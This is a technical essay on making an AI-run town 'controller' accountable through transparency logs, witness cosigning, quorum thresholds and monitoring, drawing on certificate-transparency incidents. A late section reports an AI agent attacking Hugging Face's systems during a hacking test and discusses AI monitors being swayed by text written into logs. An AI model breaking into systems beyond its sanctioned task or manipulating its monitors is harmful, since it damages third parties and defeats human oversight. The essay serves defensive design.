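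Ayer (2017) published both checkpoints and the log's failed consistency proof that day in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*. (STH, for signed tree head, is the older name for a checkpoint.) Two monitors at Google had missed the split because both checked the log before and after those two minutes but not during them. Another observer, Kurt Roeckx, had downloaded entries from the restored log while it was online and later shared them. If Venafi had shown the restored log to one chosen victim instead of everyone who asked, probably none of these people would have seen it.

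In the discussion that followed, Laurie opposed dropping the log. He argued that no log can be perfectly reliable and that every certificate had ended up in the correct version, so software could ignore the one bad checkpoint. Ayer replied that Venafi's actions were "indistinguishable from those of a malicious log", since a dishonest operator could also blame a technical fault. Monitors that had accepted the bad checkpoint were also rejecting all the log's new entries. On March 13, the log briefly signed a checkpoint for an empty tree after another backup error. The next day, Sleevi (2017) announced in *Upcoming Log Removal* that Chrome would stop accepting the log's proof of logging for new certificates. This affected fewer than 2,000 certificates.

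Other split views had similar origins. *Upcoming CT Log Removal* (Sleevi, 2016) reports that a log run by the Spanish certificate authority Izenpe presented two conflicting views because its operator had used the same key for a test log. In the discussion that began with *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs* (Ayer, 2020), the log operator TrustAsia explained that it had accidentally connected a test machine to its live system. Two of its logs were affected, and Chrome retired both.

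Ayer lists no deliberate split view among the causes, and the public reports on these three cases do not describe one. This is only modestly reassuring, because the record contains only splits that somebody noticed. Accidental splits reach whoever happens to be looking, but a deliberate split could go unnoticed because it would target someone unlikely to compare their view of the log with other people's.

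The web can be strict because it has many logs. After a flipped bit ruined a log called Yeti 2022, agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) explained that websites would be unaffected because certificates carry promises from several logs. The town has only one log, so after a split it would have to start a new one with a new key from the last checkpoint that everyone shared, and decide whether to believe the controller's explanation. Laurie's leniency would be risky here, because a controller that can blame a backup error could hide at least one power cut without penalty.

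### A controller that runs the network

Every form of gossip requires readers to compare checkpoints over a route that the log's keeper does not control. Li and colleagues state that a server cannot keep up a fork between users who are online and know of each other, provided it cannot disrupt their communication. Chuat and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot block every client's reports to a monitor. A certificate log's operator usually has no control over the connections between its readers, but the town's controller might run the whole network.

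Such a controller could replace messages as well as block them. If B's breaker sent R6 to household B without protection, the controller could substitute R6′ on the way. B would find a valid signature, because the controller had signed R6′ too. The breaker should therefore sign everything it sends with its own key, and B should get the matching public key from someone other than the controller.

The controller can only delay or block signed messages, and the resulting silence is itself a warning. Li and colleagues suggest that cautious users stop working with their files whenever they lose contact with each other. Similarly, a breaker that loses contact with the neighbors could reject commands until it regains contact. But an ordinary network fault would then leave household A unable to use its own power supply or door lock, so the town might accept this rule for power cuts but little else.

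People can also compare checkpoints without a network. The breaker could show the size and root of its latest checkpoint on a small display. Household B could work out the root of its own log at that size and compare all 44 characters, because a controller that writes both logs could make the first ten match by trying about a billion variations of each. A mismatch would convince B that the logs differ, but B would need a copy of the signed checkpoint from the breaker to convince anyone else.

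Because the two logs can never rejoin, one such comparison can expose the split long after the power cut. Chuat and colleagues similarly say that if a government deceived a whole country, a single traveler whose device contacted an honest server abroad would probably reveal it. A visitor could carry the town's checkpoints out in the same way. But if the controller also designs the breaker's display and the visitor's phone, it can make both show whatever root the reader expects.

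## Witnesses who sign before anyone relies on the log

Witness cosigning can protect household B even if the controller carries all of B's messages, which gossip cannot do. Before anyone relies on a checkpoint, the log has to collect signatures on it from several outside parties, called witnesses, which compare checkpoints to check that the log has only grown. B's breaker holds a list of the witnesses' public keys and rejects any checkpoint that too few of them have signed. It can verify the signatures without contacting anyone, so the controller gains nothing by cutting the breaker off from the rest of the town.

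Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, proposed that clients accept a statement from any widely trusted authority, such as a certificate authority or a publisher of software updates, only after witnesses have cosigned it. They assume that the attacker may control the client's whole internet connection, the authority's secret key and up to *f* of the witnesses. A client that demands *f* + 1 cosignatures then knows that at least one honest witness has seen the statement, so the attacker cannot keep a forgery secret without corrupting more witnesses.

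In June 2026, Rasmus Dahlberg used the San Bernardino case as an example on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that logs the use of signing keys. In that case, the FBI wanted Apple to make special software for one locked iPhone. Gossip would not have revealed such an update, because the phone was isolated. A phone that required cosignatures would have accepted the update only if witnesses had signed a log that included it.

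The disadvantage is that the log has to wait for the witnesses. In tests by Syta and colleagues, 8,192 simulated witnesses took slightly over two seconds on average to cosign a statement, with a delay of 200 milliseconds for each round trip between them. The witnesses formed a tree and merged their signatures as they passed them up, so the final signature usually took up less than 100 bytes. Collecting separate signatures was faster for small groups but became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. The town might have ten witnesses, so it could collect their signatures separately.

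### One exchange between the log and a witness

The current rules are in *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification from C2SP, a community project for cryptographic standards. Suppose a newspaper in another town acts as a witness. It last cosigned the log at six entries, with the root R6, and the log now has eight. The exchange works as follows:

1. The log sends the newspaper the old size (6), a consistency proof and its signed checkpoint for size 8.
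2. The newspaper checks the log's signature. It rejects logs it does not know and signatures it cannot verify.
3. It checks that 6 is the size it last cosigned. If not, it replies with the right size, and the log can try again with a proof that starts there.
4. It checks that the proof connects the R6 in its own records to the R8 in the new checkpoint.
5. If everything matches, it saves the new checkpoint and only then returns its cosignature, which includes the time.

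If the proof fails, the newspaper must refuse to sign, but it may keep the request. The log signed the inconsistent checkpoint in the request, so the request could be evidence of misconduct.

The newspaper needs to store only one checkpoint per log, but simultaneous requests could make it replace a newer checkpoint with an older one. Suppose requests for sizes 7 and 8 arrive together, and both pass the checks before either is saved. If the newspaper saves size 8 first and size 7 second, it no longer has a record of the last entry, and the controller could later replace that entry without failing a check. The protocol therefore requires witnesses to check the old size and save the new checkpoint as a single step that no other request can interrupt.

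A new witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare with the first one it receives from a log. The old size is zero and the proof is empty, so the witness accepts any history from the log. The town should therefore appoint its witnesses before the controller starts work, and treat a witness that loses its records, for example through a disk failure, as a new one.

### What a witness vouches for

*Transparency Log Cosignatures* defines a cosignature as a witness's statement only that, at the stated time, the largest consistent version of the log it had seen had the cosigned root.

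The witness does not vouch for the entries. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a log of firmware, the software built into devices, where a witness could not tell whether the firmware was legitimate. The town's witnesses would know even less because the log hides each entry's details behind a commitment, so they would cosign a checkpoint that covers the power cut at household B as readily as any other.

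Under the basic protocol, a witness receives only hashes, but it may make further promises, for example that it has copied the log up to the checkpoint's size. Each key must stand for one fixed set of promises, so that the key shows which promises a breaker is relying on.

A witness's signature also doesn't rule out another version of the log. The newspaper has seen R6 and would refuse to sign R6′, the conflicting root from the split view of the power cut, but an honest witness that has seen only R6′ would sign it. Syta and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an authority could get two histories cosigned by separate groups of honest witnesses. Whether this can happen depends on how many signatures each reader requires.

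### How many signatures are enough

Suppose there are *n* witnesses. Breakers and other actuators require *k* cosignatures, and monitors, including households that read the log themselves, require *m*. To show them different logs, the controller needs *k* witnesses to sign one version and *m* to sign the other. The two groups together cannot contain more than *n* witnesses, so at least *k* + *m* − *n* belong to both. These witnesses have signed two conflicting versions, which an honest witness never does. If *f* witnesses are dishonest, a split view is therefore impossible when

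*k* + *m* − *n* > *f*

If the inequality does not hold, the controller can arrange the groups so that only dishonest witnesses belong to both. The table shows some rules for ten witnesses. The last column gives how many can be offline before breakers or monitors run short of signatures.

| Breakers require | Monitors require | Smallest overlap | Dishonest witnesses tolerated | Witnesses that can be offline |
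|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 0 | Not safe even if all are honest | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

In the first row, the controller shows witnesses 1 to 3 the version with the power cut and witnesses 4 to 10 the harmless version. All ten follow the protocol, so B's breaker gets its three signatures, and household B gets seven signatures on a log that omits the power cut. If B required an eighth, the controller would have to ask one of the first three witnesses, which would refuse. The commenter agwa warned about this case in a Hacker News thread that noident started about Valsorda's keyserver. Valsorda's post had suggested that a minority rule was possible, though the keyserver does not use one.

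A rule of 7 and 7 tolerates three dishonest witnesses. It is an instance of the general result, cited by Syta and colleagues, that 3*f* + 1 witnesses can include *f* dishonest ones if every reader requires 2*f* + 1 signatures. A dishonest witness can also refuse to sign. Under a 9 and 9 rule, which looks much safer in the table, two refusals would stop every breaker from accepting commands, whereas the 7 and 7 rule still works after three.

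Equal thresholds are also more practical, because if monitors need more cosignatures than actuators do, someone has to collect and deliver the extra ones. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* has no mechanism for this yet, but it suggests that some logs could gather the extra signatures in the background, while others might need the witnesses to deal with monitors directly. With both thresholds at 7, the checkpoint that satisfied the breaker also has enough cosignatures for household B.

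All of this assumes that breakers and monitors have the same list of witnesses. If B's breaker trusted ten witnesses and B's phone trusted ten others, the two groups would not overlap. Sigsum's *Getting started* notes that these systems depend on users' software and monitors both having the correct policy.

### A rule that counted the same log twice

Software can also get the counting wrong. Sigstore-go is a code library that programs use to check software signatures recorded in Sigstore's logs. A program could require proof from several logs to protect against a single compromised one. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026), published in July, the library counted the entries it had verified, not the logs they came from, so two forged entries at different positions in one compromised log could count as two logs. The library could also count one certificate log several times if it verified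 a certificate along several paths.

The flaw has a medium severity score of 5.9 out of 10, and version 1.2.0 fixes it. Docker's *CVE-2026-49834* lists only one workaround for older versions, which is to rely on trusted logs. The flaw affected only programs that required more than one log for extra protection. Cosign, a widely used signing tool, was unaffected only because it never requires more than one.

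The town's breakers could easily make the same mistake with witnesses. Under the C2SP protocol, a witness may return more than one signature on a checkpoint, and the protocol's sample reply contains two from a witness called w1 and one from w2. A witness might do this while moving from an older type of signature to one that resists quantum computers. A breaker that counted signatures would count three witnesses in that reply instead of two. To apply the 7 and 7 rule correctly, it has to count how many different witnesses on its list have signed.

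### Old checkpoints with valid signatures

The controller can also hide the power cut from household B without creating a second version of the log. Suppose all ten witnesses cosign the checkpoint for size 5 at 13:00. At 14:00, the controller adds the power cut as entry 5, gets witnesses 1 to 7 to cosign the checkpoint for size 6, and sends that checkpoint to B's breaker, which cuts the power. Whenever B's phone requests the latest checkpoint, the controller sends the one for size 5, which has ten valid cosignatures and is consistent with everything B has seen.

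Participants in a discussion recorded by Sigsum (2021) described this attack and a subtler version, in which the log occasionally gives a monitor newer checkpoints but always keeps it well behind. They pointed out that neither attack leaves proof of misconduct, because the log and the witnesses have signed only one history. The quorum rule does not help by itself, since it only rules out conflicting versions of the log.

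The remedy is to check the time in each cosignature. At 16:00, B's phone could require seven cosignatures less than an hour old. The honest witnesses among the first seven have signed size 6 and will not sign size 5 again. Witnesses 8 to 10 have not seen size 6, so they would renew their cosignatures on size 5 on request. With three dishonest witnesses among the first seven, the controller could get six recent cosignatures, one too few. The phone must check the time on all seven, because if it required only one recent cosignature, witness 8 could unknowingly help the controller deceive B.

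This check would either reveal any power cut more than an hour old or leave B's phone without a recent checkpoint, which is itself a warning. A stricter limit would leave less time to hide a cut, but the log would have to renew its cosignatures more often. Valsorda's keyserver renews them only once a day when nothing has changed, so its monitors have to accept checkpoints about a day old. The town's log would gain two or three entries a second, so B could reasonably insist on cosignatures from the past minute.

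The check is easy to forget. Valsorda left it out of the keyserver's monitoring tool at first and later added it in about 15 lines of code.

In the Sigsum discussion, Martin Hutchinson doubted that this was the witnesses' job. He thought monitors should seek out checkpoints from many sources, and that witnesses mainly protect the people who rely on entries. Dahlberg replied that this puts a large burden on monitors, and that it would be odd to need a form of gossip for a problem witnesses could solve once and for all. Dahlberg's position suits the town better, because a household whose network belongs to the controller has no other sources to consult.

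The discussion also identified a weakness, since nobody can prove afterward that a witness misstated the time, just as nobody can prove that someone backdated a signed document. Some lies would still come to light. For example, a witness that cosigned size 6 with the time 14:00 and size 5 with the time 15:30 has contradicted itself, because size 5 was no longer the largest version it had seen.

B's phone also needs to know the correct time, and the controller might set its clock. Syta and colleagues built a service that could help. A client sends it a random number and receives a cosigned record of the current time that covers this number. The controller could block the reply, but it could not substitute an old one, because nobody knew the number in advance.

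### The witness network in late 2026

Valsorda, in *Modern Transparency Logs*, called the witness network "the part of a transparency system you can't build alone". A log's operator can write all the other software but cannot supply its own independent observers, so developers have been building a shared network of witnesses that can serve many unrelated logs.

Its first version, OmniWitness, came from TrustFabric, the Google team that maintains the company's certificate logs. It covered Go's checksum database and the logs of Sigsum, Sigstore, Android and LVFS, a service that distributes firmware updates for Linux computers. Volunteers had trouble keeping their software and lists of logs up to date, so TrustFabric developed ArmoredWitness, a small device that a custodian only has to plug in. Its hardware and software designs are public, and its firmware updates are recorded in their own transparency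 log. transparency.dev reported that custodians had 15 of the devices.

By late 2026, several organizations were running witnesses, but many of these were still for testing:

| Operator | Witnesses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Google (TrustFabric) | One for development, one for staging (a final trial before production) | Production witness in preparation |
| IPng Networks | One for testing, one for staging | Production witness under construction, with no launch date |
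| Geomys | One for staging | Operator expects bugs; runs on the same machine as its production certificate logs |

IPng Networks, which also runs certificate logs, has tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests per second, so capacity is unlikely to be the main obstacle. It promises to support both its witnesses until December 2029 but runs them on a best-effort basis. Geomys monitors its witness but does not page anyone at night if it fails. Google does the same with its staging witness.

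This would not be reliable enough for the town. If four of ten witnesses went offline over a weekend, a breaker that needed seven cosignatures would reject every command until Monday. In January 2025, a contributor to the Sigsum mailing list told someone able to run a production service that another witness would be more valuable than another log. The town would probably have to pay its witnesses and require them to be available around the clock.

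Cloudflare's *Key Transparency Auditor* is an outside observer of a similar kind, meant for logs of encryption keys in messaging systems such as WhatsApp.

### Witnesses within the controller's reach

The quorum rule assumes a fixed number of dishonest witnesses. In the town, that number depends on how many witnesses the controller can corrupt, and ten listed witnesses may not be ten independent parties. The 15 ArmoredWitness devices have different custodians, but transparency.dev counts TrustFabric as the single "reputational unit" behind them, meaning the organization whose reputation is at stake. A rule that required eight of those devices would still depend heavily on TrustFabric, which is one team at Google.

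*Log diversity requirements group at the CT policy days* (Messeri, 2017) records an earlier discussion of how to tell whether certificate logs are independent. The participants considered who owns the operator, which governments can put pressure on it, what software it uses, and who has access to its machines. They could check where a company has its headquarters, but could do little to check what software it was running. For ownership, one option was to accept an operator's claim of independence and "be angry" if it turned out to be false.

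The controller could exploit each of these. Suppose four of the ten witnesses rent servers in a data center that the controller manages. If it copied their keys, it would have four dishonest witnesses, one more than the 7 and 7 rule tolerates, even though their operators were honest. A flaw in shared software would have the same effect. IPng Networks and Google both use witness software from the OmniWitness project, so one bug could affect both.

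The town could limit this by counting groups instead of individuals. Syta and colleagues suggest dividing witnesses by region and requiring enough signatures from each of several regions, so that a region with many witnesses cannot outvote the others. The town could group its witnesses by data center, software and supplier, so that four witnesses in one building would count as one.

In the design by Syta and colleagues, the authority chooses the witnesses, which would let the controller appoint ten of its own programs. The town cannot let everyone join either, because the controller could invent thousands of volunteers. Syta and colleagues regard this as a basic limitation of cosigning and recommend supplementing it with gossip, which anyone can join. The town would have to choose the witnesses itself and store the list in the breakers, where the controller could not change it through a software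 update.

Blocking messages defeats gossip but is much less useful against witnesses. If the controller cuts off four of the ten, the breakers run short of signatures and stop obeying the controller. It might still do this to persuade the town that the rule is dangerous and should require only three signatures. A fallback that the controller cannot operate would give it less reason to try. Syta and colleagues suggest that a phone could accept an update with few or no cosignatures if its owner unlocks it and starts the installation by hand. A button on household A's breaker could similarly let A approve a single command during an outage, provided that the button could only be pressed by hand.

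Pressure on the people who run the witnesses is harder to prevent. A witness operator who lives in the town depends on the controller for power, locks and perhaps medicine. Operators in other towns would be safer, but a controller that acts in everyone's affairs might be able to pressure them too. An operator who gives in still takes a risk, because two conflicting checkpoints signed by the same witness would prove the misconduct to anyone who obtained both.

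The machines are easier to protect than the people. A witness has to verify a signature, compute a few dozen hashes and store one checkpoint, which a very old computer can do. The town could therefore run its witnesses on hardware built before the controller existed, with software short enough for a person to read in full.

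## Who reads the log, and what each reader can check

Witnesses don't read entries, so ten honest witnesses could cosign a log that records the power cut at household B without anyone learning of it. Somebody has to open the entries and compare them with what the household asked for. The whole audit consists of four checks, which different readers can make:

| Check | Question | Who can make it | What they need |
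|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Has the log only grown? | Anyone | An old checkpoint, a new one and a consistency proof |
| Logging | Is this command in the log? | The actuator that received it | The command, its entry and an inclusion proof |
| Validity | Does a valid request cover this entry? | Anyone with the keys | The entry's opening, the register of requests and the household's public key |
| Origin | Did the household really make that request? | Only the household | Its own knowledge |

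The town can let strangers run the growth check because it reveals nothing about any household. The actuator runs the logging check because it receives the command, and no one can detect a missing entry from the log alone.

The validity check requires the household's public key, which confirms the signature on the request, and the opening, which makes the entry's hidden details readable. If B gives its openings to a monitor, the monitor can apply the five conditions on B's behalf, but it also learns B's private details. The check only compares signatures, times and limits, so B's own phone could run it without revealing those details to anyone.

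Entry 5 fails the validity check because it cites no request, so a monitor with the opening could report it even if B were away. The origin check matters when a request exists but B did not make it. Suppose the controller copied B's private key from B's phone, signed a request for a Tuesday power cut and filed it in the register on Monday. The signature would verify, and the power cut would fall within the request's limits. Every reader except B would conclude that B had invited the power cut.

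### What a household can delegate

Monitors on the web depend on their customers in the same way. In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz (2026) built a detailed formal model of certificate logs and tested it with an automated proof tool. In this model, a monitor can recognize a bad certificate only because the domain's owner has told it what a correct one contains. The paper also considers a user who telephones the website's owner to compare certificates, which would work, but nobody could do it for every website.

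Household B could delegate part of the origin check by keeping its own list of requests and giving a monitor a copy. The monitor would report any request in the register that was not on the list. But the list still has to come from B, and if B's phone both writes the list and holds the signing key, whoever takes over the phone can add a forged request to both the list and the register. Alternatively, an auditor could telephone a random sample of households, read out their recent requests and ask whether they made them. This check would also depend on the households, because only they could answer.

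The check can be quick, because a household can review its requests instead of the interventions they cover. The controller might act 55 times a day in B's home, but one heating request could cover thousands of those actions over a winter. B might have only a few new requests to review each week. Even so, people may approve a short list without reading it, as many participants in Yan's experiment seem to have done. In a household of several people, one person might also mistakenly report another's request as forged. Giving each resident a separate key would help.

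B's answer may not convince anyone else. A household that regrets a request could falsely deny having made it, and the signature protects the controller against this. If a household denied a request that had a valid signature, a court would have to decide whether somebody had stolen the key or the household was lying. Entry 5 would be easier to judge because it cites no request.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

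Even an expert reader can miss log entries that concern it. The internet company Cloudflare runs certificate logs and a monitor that warns customers about unexpected certificates. It also runs a service at the internet address 1.1.1.1, where millions of devices look up domain names. A device has to reach this service before it can look up any name, so the service's certificate must contain the numerical address.

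Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said it had been testing its own systems and had entered the addresses incorrectly. It revoked the first certificate after 33 minutes and several others within five minutes, but three were still valid at the start of September 2025. Fina had submitted the certificates to public logs, where anyone could have found them.

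Outsiders noticed before Cloudflare did:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1, 05:23 | Someone posts about a possible unauthorized certificate on the discussion site Hacker News |
| September 2, 04:50 | Cloudflare receives a report through its program for security researchers but misjudges it |
| September 3, 02:35 | Cloudflare misjudges a second report |
| September 3, 10:59 | Cloudflare's team notices a message on a public mailing list about certificate logs |
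| September 3, 12:08 | Cloudflare declares an incident |
| September 3, 12:23 | Cloudflare has found nine of the twelve certificates |
| September 4, 06:33 | Fina revokes the last certificate |

Cloudflare admitted three failures. Its monitor did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Its alerts were also poorly filtered, and the company had too many names and certificates for staff to review them all by hand. Because the alerts were so noisy, Cloudflare had not enabled them for all its domains.

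Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. An attacker would have needed a certificate's private key and a way to intercept traffic, and the victim's device would have had to trust Fina. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla did not. Fina said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

The company called the detection "a lucky one". Browsers require proof that a certificate has been logged, but most programs that look up domain names do not, so a dishonest authority could have kept the certificates out of the logs and still used them against those programs. The town's breakers would remove the need for luck, but only for commands that pass through them.

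The certificates would have looked odd to an attentive stranger. They combined a famous address with test names, most of which nobody had registered, and at least one named a fictional company, TEST D.D. Strangers could therefore raise the alarm, although only Cloudflare could confirm that it had not ordered the certificates. The town would lose most of this help if it hid the details of each entry for privacy. A stranger who read entry 5 would see only two hashes and have no reason to suspect anything. B could reduce this loss by sharing its openings with a relative or neighbor it trusts.

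The problem of noisy alerts would carry over almost unchanged. If B's phone announced all 55 interventions a day, B would probably turn the notices off within a week. The phone should silently check that each entry is valid and interrupt B only when an entry fails the check or a new request appears in B's name.

### How reliable monitoring services are

Most domain owners rely on a monitoring service because reading the logs would be too much work. *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) estimated that even the smallest sufficient set of logs grew by 5 million records, or about 28 gigabytes, a day in 2018. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites 15 million new records a day for 2022.

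In October 2018, Li, Lin and colleagues asked five monitoring services for all the unexpired certificates of 1,000 popular websites. They combined the answers and found that the share each service had missed ranged from 12.6% for Censys to 52.3% for Google's monitor. They also obtained 102 certificates for their own domains. Four of the services returned every certificate within eight hours of its submission to the logs, but Facebook's monitor still lacked 21 about four weeks after the first batch.

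Ayer, whose company SSLMate runs one of the five services, disputed the findings in a 2023 discussion that began with Kimura (2023), in *Reliability of Monitors*. Ayer said that the researchers had read only the first page of multi-page answers, and that they had counted certificates no browser would accept and drafts the service had deliberately replaced with the final versions. Ayer also said that they could not name one valid certificate that was really missing. The researchers took up some of these points, but Ayer argued that a later version of the study still matched drafts to certificates incorrectly.

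Ayer has a commercial interest in the matter, but these complaints are specific and make the 47.1% reported for SSLMate hard to rely on. Most of the complaints do not directly concern the other four services. The test with 102 known certificates is stronger evidence, because the researchers knew the right answer. It suggests that most services handled simple cases well and that one had a serious backlog.

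Sun and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the first, ran a 52-day trial in early 2020 and found 14 potential flaws in six services. One service's search was case-sensitive, so an attacker could have obtained a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" and a search for the usual spelling would not have found it. Like Cloudflare's failure to send alerts about numerical addresses, this flaw hid a category of certificates, and an attacker who knew about it could have used it every time. These measurements are more than six years old, so they are a poor guide to current performance.

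The design of Certificate Transparency includes no check on the monitors. Sun and colleagues propose adding "watchers", programs that send the same query to several monitors, combine the answers and look for gaps. A dishonest monitor is harder to expose than a faulty one because, as Treitz points out, others can't tell whether a monitor that ignores a bad certificate ever received it. The paper sketches a remedy in which the monitor signs a receipt for what it has seen. If the domain owner later finds the bad certificate, the receipt shows that the monitor had seen it and didn't report it.

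The town would have two advantages over the web. Its log would gain about 220,000 entries a day, or only 22 megabytes at 100 bytes each, so B's phone could download all of them. Each household's entries are also numbered in sequence, and B's breaker checks the number before it acts. If a monitor reported B's entries 411 and 413, B would know that it had left out 412. Certificates for a domain name have no such numbering, because hundreds of unrelated authorities can issue them. A monitor could still hide B's newest entry for a while, but B could check for this by comparing the monitor's latest number with the one in B's breaker.

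### Chrome's audits and Google as guarantor

A monitor can find only what is in the log, so Chrome's audits look for certificates that a log promised to include and then left out. Google's *Opt-in SCT Auditing*, a design document for Chrome, divides this work between the browser, which checks the signature on each promise, and Google's servers, which check whether the log kept it. (An SCT is such a promise.)

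Chrome began with users who had chosen its "enhanced" protection against dangerous websites. DeBlasio (2021), in *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, announced a plan to include everyone who had not turned this protection off. In a discussion that started with Wang (2022), in *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*, DeBlasio described the system as it stood in October 2023:

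| Protection setting | What Chrome does |
|---|---|
| Off | No audits |
| Default | Asks Google about a small share of connections in a way that partly hides the site, and uploads the certificate only if Google should know the promise but does not |
| Enhanced | Uploads the certificate and the site's name for a small share of connections |

In *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, a thread opened by Lehmkuhl (2024), Chris Thompson, another Chrome engineer, explained that the share of connections audited is one in 10,000. He expected most users to make few audits or none. To protect privacy, a browser on the default setting may send at most three full reports in its lifetime. The audits have still caught logs that failed to include certificates as promised, including one called Sabre 2025h1.

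DeBlasio wrote in the same thread that the system works well for noticing unintended faults but is not effective against a targeted attack. Detecting one would require a sampling rate several orders of magnitude higher, which is difficult to reach while protecting privacy. Lehmkuhl calculated that a default lookup would often narrow the possibilities to about two, because people mostly visit popular sites. DeBlasio accepted that the team had overlooked this. He considered the loss of privacy small at the current sampling rate but agreed that it ruled out a higher rate under the existing design.

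These audits are worth having despite their low rate. Treitz proved that when a browser's certificate is audited this way, an honest auditor can identify a dishonest authority even if the logs are dishonest too. A monitor that receives only checkpoints can prove that the log has shown different versions, but it cannot tell whether the authority did anything wrong because it has not seen the certificate. Household B would be in the same position if it held two conflicting checkpoints but not the entry for the power cut.

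However, the auditor has to be honest, and Chrome's auditor is Google. Treitz found no such audits in Firefox or Safari, and no information about them for Edge or Brave. On Educated Guesswork, Rescorla concluded that the arrangement makes Google the guarantor that a certificate was published. Chrome's users already trust Google to write their browser, so they need little extra trust to accept this, but it is less reassuring for people who want to check on Google.

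The town's breakers check that every command is logged, so they don't need to sample. Sampling would be more useful for the telephone calls about origin, provided the caller is independent of the controller. The auditor should choose households at random, rather than interventions, because a sample of interventions would favor homes where the controller intervenes most, and a household with few devices might never get a call. Lehmkuhl observed a similar bias in Chrome's method, which mostly audits popular websites.

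### Reading 17,613 actions

Even the town's modest log is far too long for people to read line by line. For comparison, in July 2026 an AI agent running on OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of the agent's hacking skills. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) replays 17,613 of the agent's actions from July 9 to 13, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The town's controller would make 17,613 log entries in about two hours.

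Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company used AI both to notice the attack and to reconstruct it. A language model sorted through security alerts, and a combination of these alerts revealed the break-in. AI agents then read the log of the attacker's actions, worked out the order of events, identified which passwords and other credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

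The count covers only actions "that we were able to recover", according to the company's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026), investigators combined Hugging Face's own logs with logs that the agent itself had left on an outside machine it was using as a base. The real number of actions may be higher, since readers can't find actions that were never logged, however fast they read.

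Hugging Face's investigators also had a harder task than the town's readers would, because they had to work out what thousands of improvised commands were for. The town's entries have fixed fields, so an ordinary program can test all 220,000 daily entries for validity without interpreting them. The volume would be a serious problem only if the town accepted requests that a machine can't check.

### AI monitors

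An AI monitor would be most useful for spotting suspicious patterns that pass the validity check. For example, it might notice that B signed twenty unusual requests within an hour of a conversation the controller started. It could also explain an entry in plain words to someone who does not know what a relay is. But AI judgment is a poor replacement for mechanical comparison. When Dai and colleagues asked two models whether records were faithful, both missed many false records and rejected honest ones.

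The monitor might also share the controller's faults if the same company trained both on similar data. It could then find the controller's excuse for cutting B's power as convincing as the controller did. It is hard to say how likely this is, but using models from different developers should reduce the risk. The controller might also try to persuade the monitor through text it writes into the log. The town could prevent most of this by allowing only fixed fields and no free text.

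A monitor that depends on the controller for electricity, computers or a network connection could fail exactly when B needs it, even without any bad intent. Hugging Face first tried to analyze its log with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. The company had to run GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines instead. It advises others to have a capable model tested and ready before an incident. The town should likewise keep its monitors on equipment the controller does not run.

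The safest design would let an AI monitor raise alarms but never dismiss one. A short, fixed program would check growth and validity and send any entry that failed to the household, regardless of the AI's assessment. The AI could then add warnings about entries that had passed. A bad AI monitor might waste people's time, but it could not hide an entry that the fixed program had flagged.

The origin check would remain a problem, because households will want to hand it to an assistant. If the same assistant signs B's requests and later confirms that B made them, its confirmation is no evidence that B did, because somebody who had taken over the assistant could request the power cut and then confirm that B had requested it. B should at least use separate systems for signing and confirming, and should itself review the list of new requests from time to time.

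Legal duties so far concern keeping records more than reading them. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. This duty applies from December 2, 2027 to some high-risk uses and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A controller could also comply by keeping a log that nobody reads, so the town would need its own rule that names the monitors, pays for them and gives every household the means to check its own entries.

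## How long a violation takes to surface

A power cut can do damage before anyone reads the log. The delay between a violation and an effective response has five parts:

1. From the action to its entry in the log
2. From the entry to a signed checkpoint that covers it
3. From the checkpoint to a monitor that downloads the new entries
4. From the download to an alarm, when a person or program recognizes that an entry is wrong
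5. From the alarm to someone who can act on it

Certificate logs and the key directories of messaging apps provide real figures for most parts of this delay. Engineers have cut the second part from a day to about a second, but the later parts can still take months.

### From the action to a checkpoint

If an action is never logged, the first part of the delay never ends. Until recently, some web certificates could go unlogged. According to DigiCert, a certificate authority, Chrome used to require logging only for certificates intended for browsers, and gave authorities until June 15, 2026 to start logging all certificates. The town's breakers require an inclusion proof before they act on a command, so the first two parts of the delay end before the power is cut.

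On the web, the second part has a formal limit called the maximum merge delay, which Dowling and colleagues define as the longest time a log may take to include a certificate after promising to do so. Older logs commonly set it at 24 hours. Four of the five late inclusions that Ayer counted happened in 2024 and 2025.

Newer "static" logs, which publish their entries as plain files, are much faster. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* allows them a merge delay of at most one minute. DeBlasio (2025) explained in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* that the shorter limit supports rapid detection. The limit is not zero because a log can include an entry slightly before outsiders can download it.

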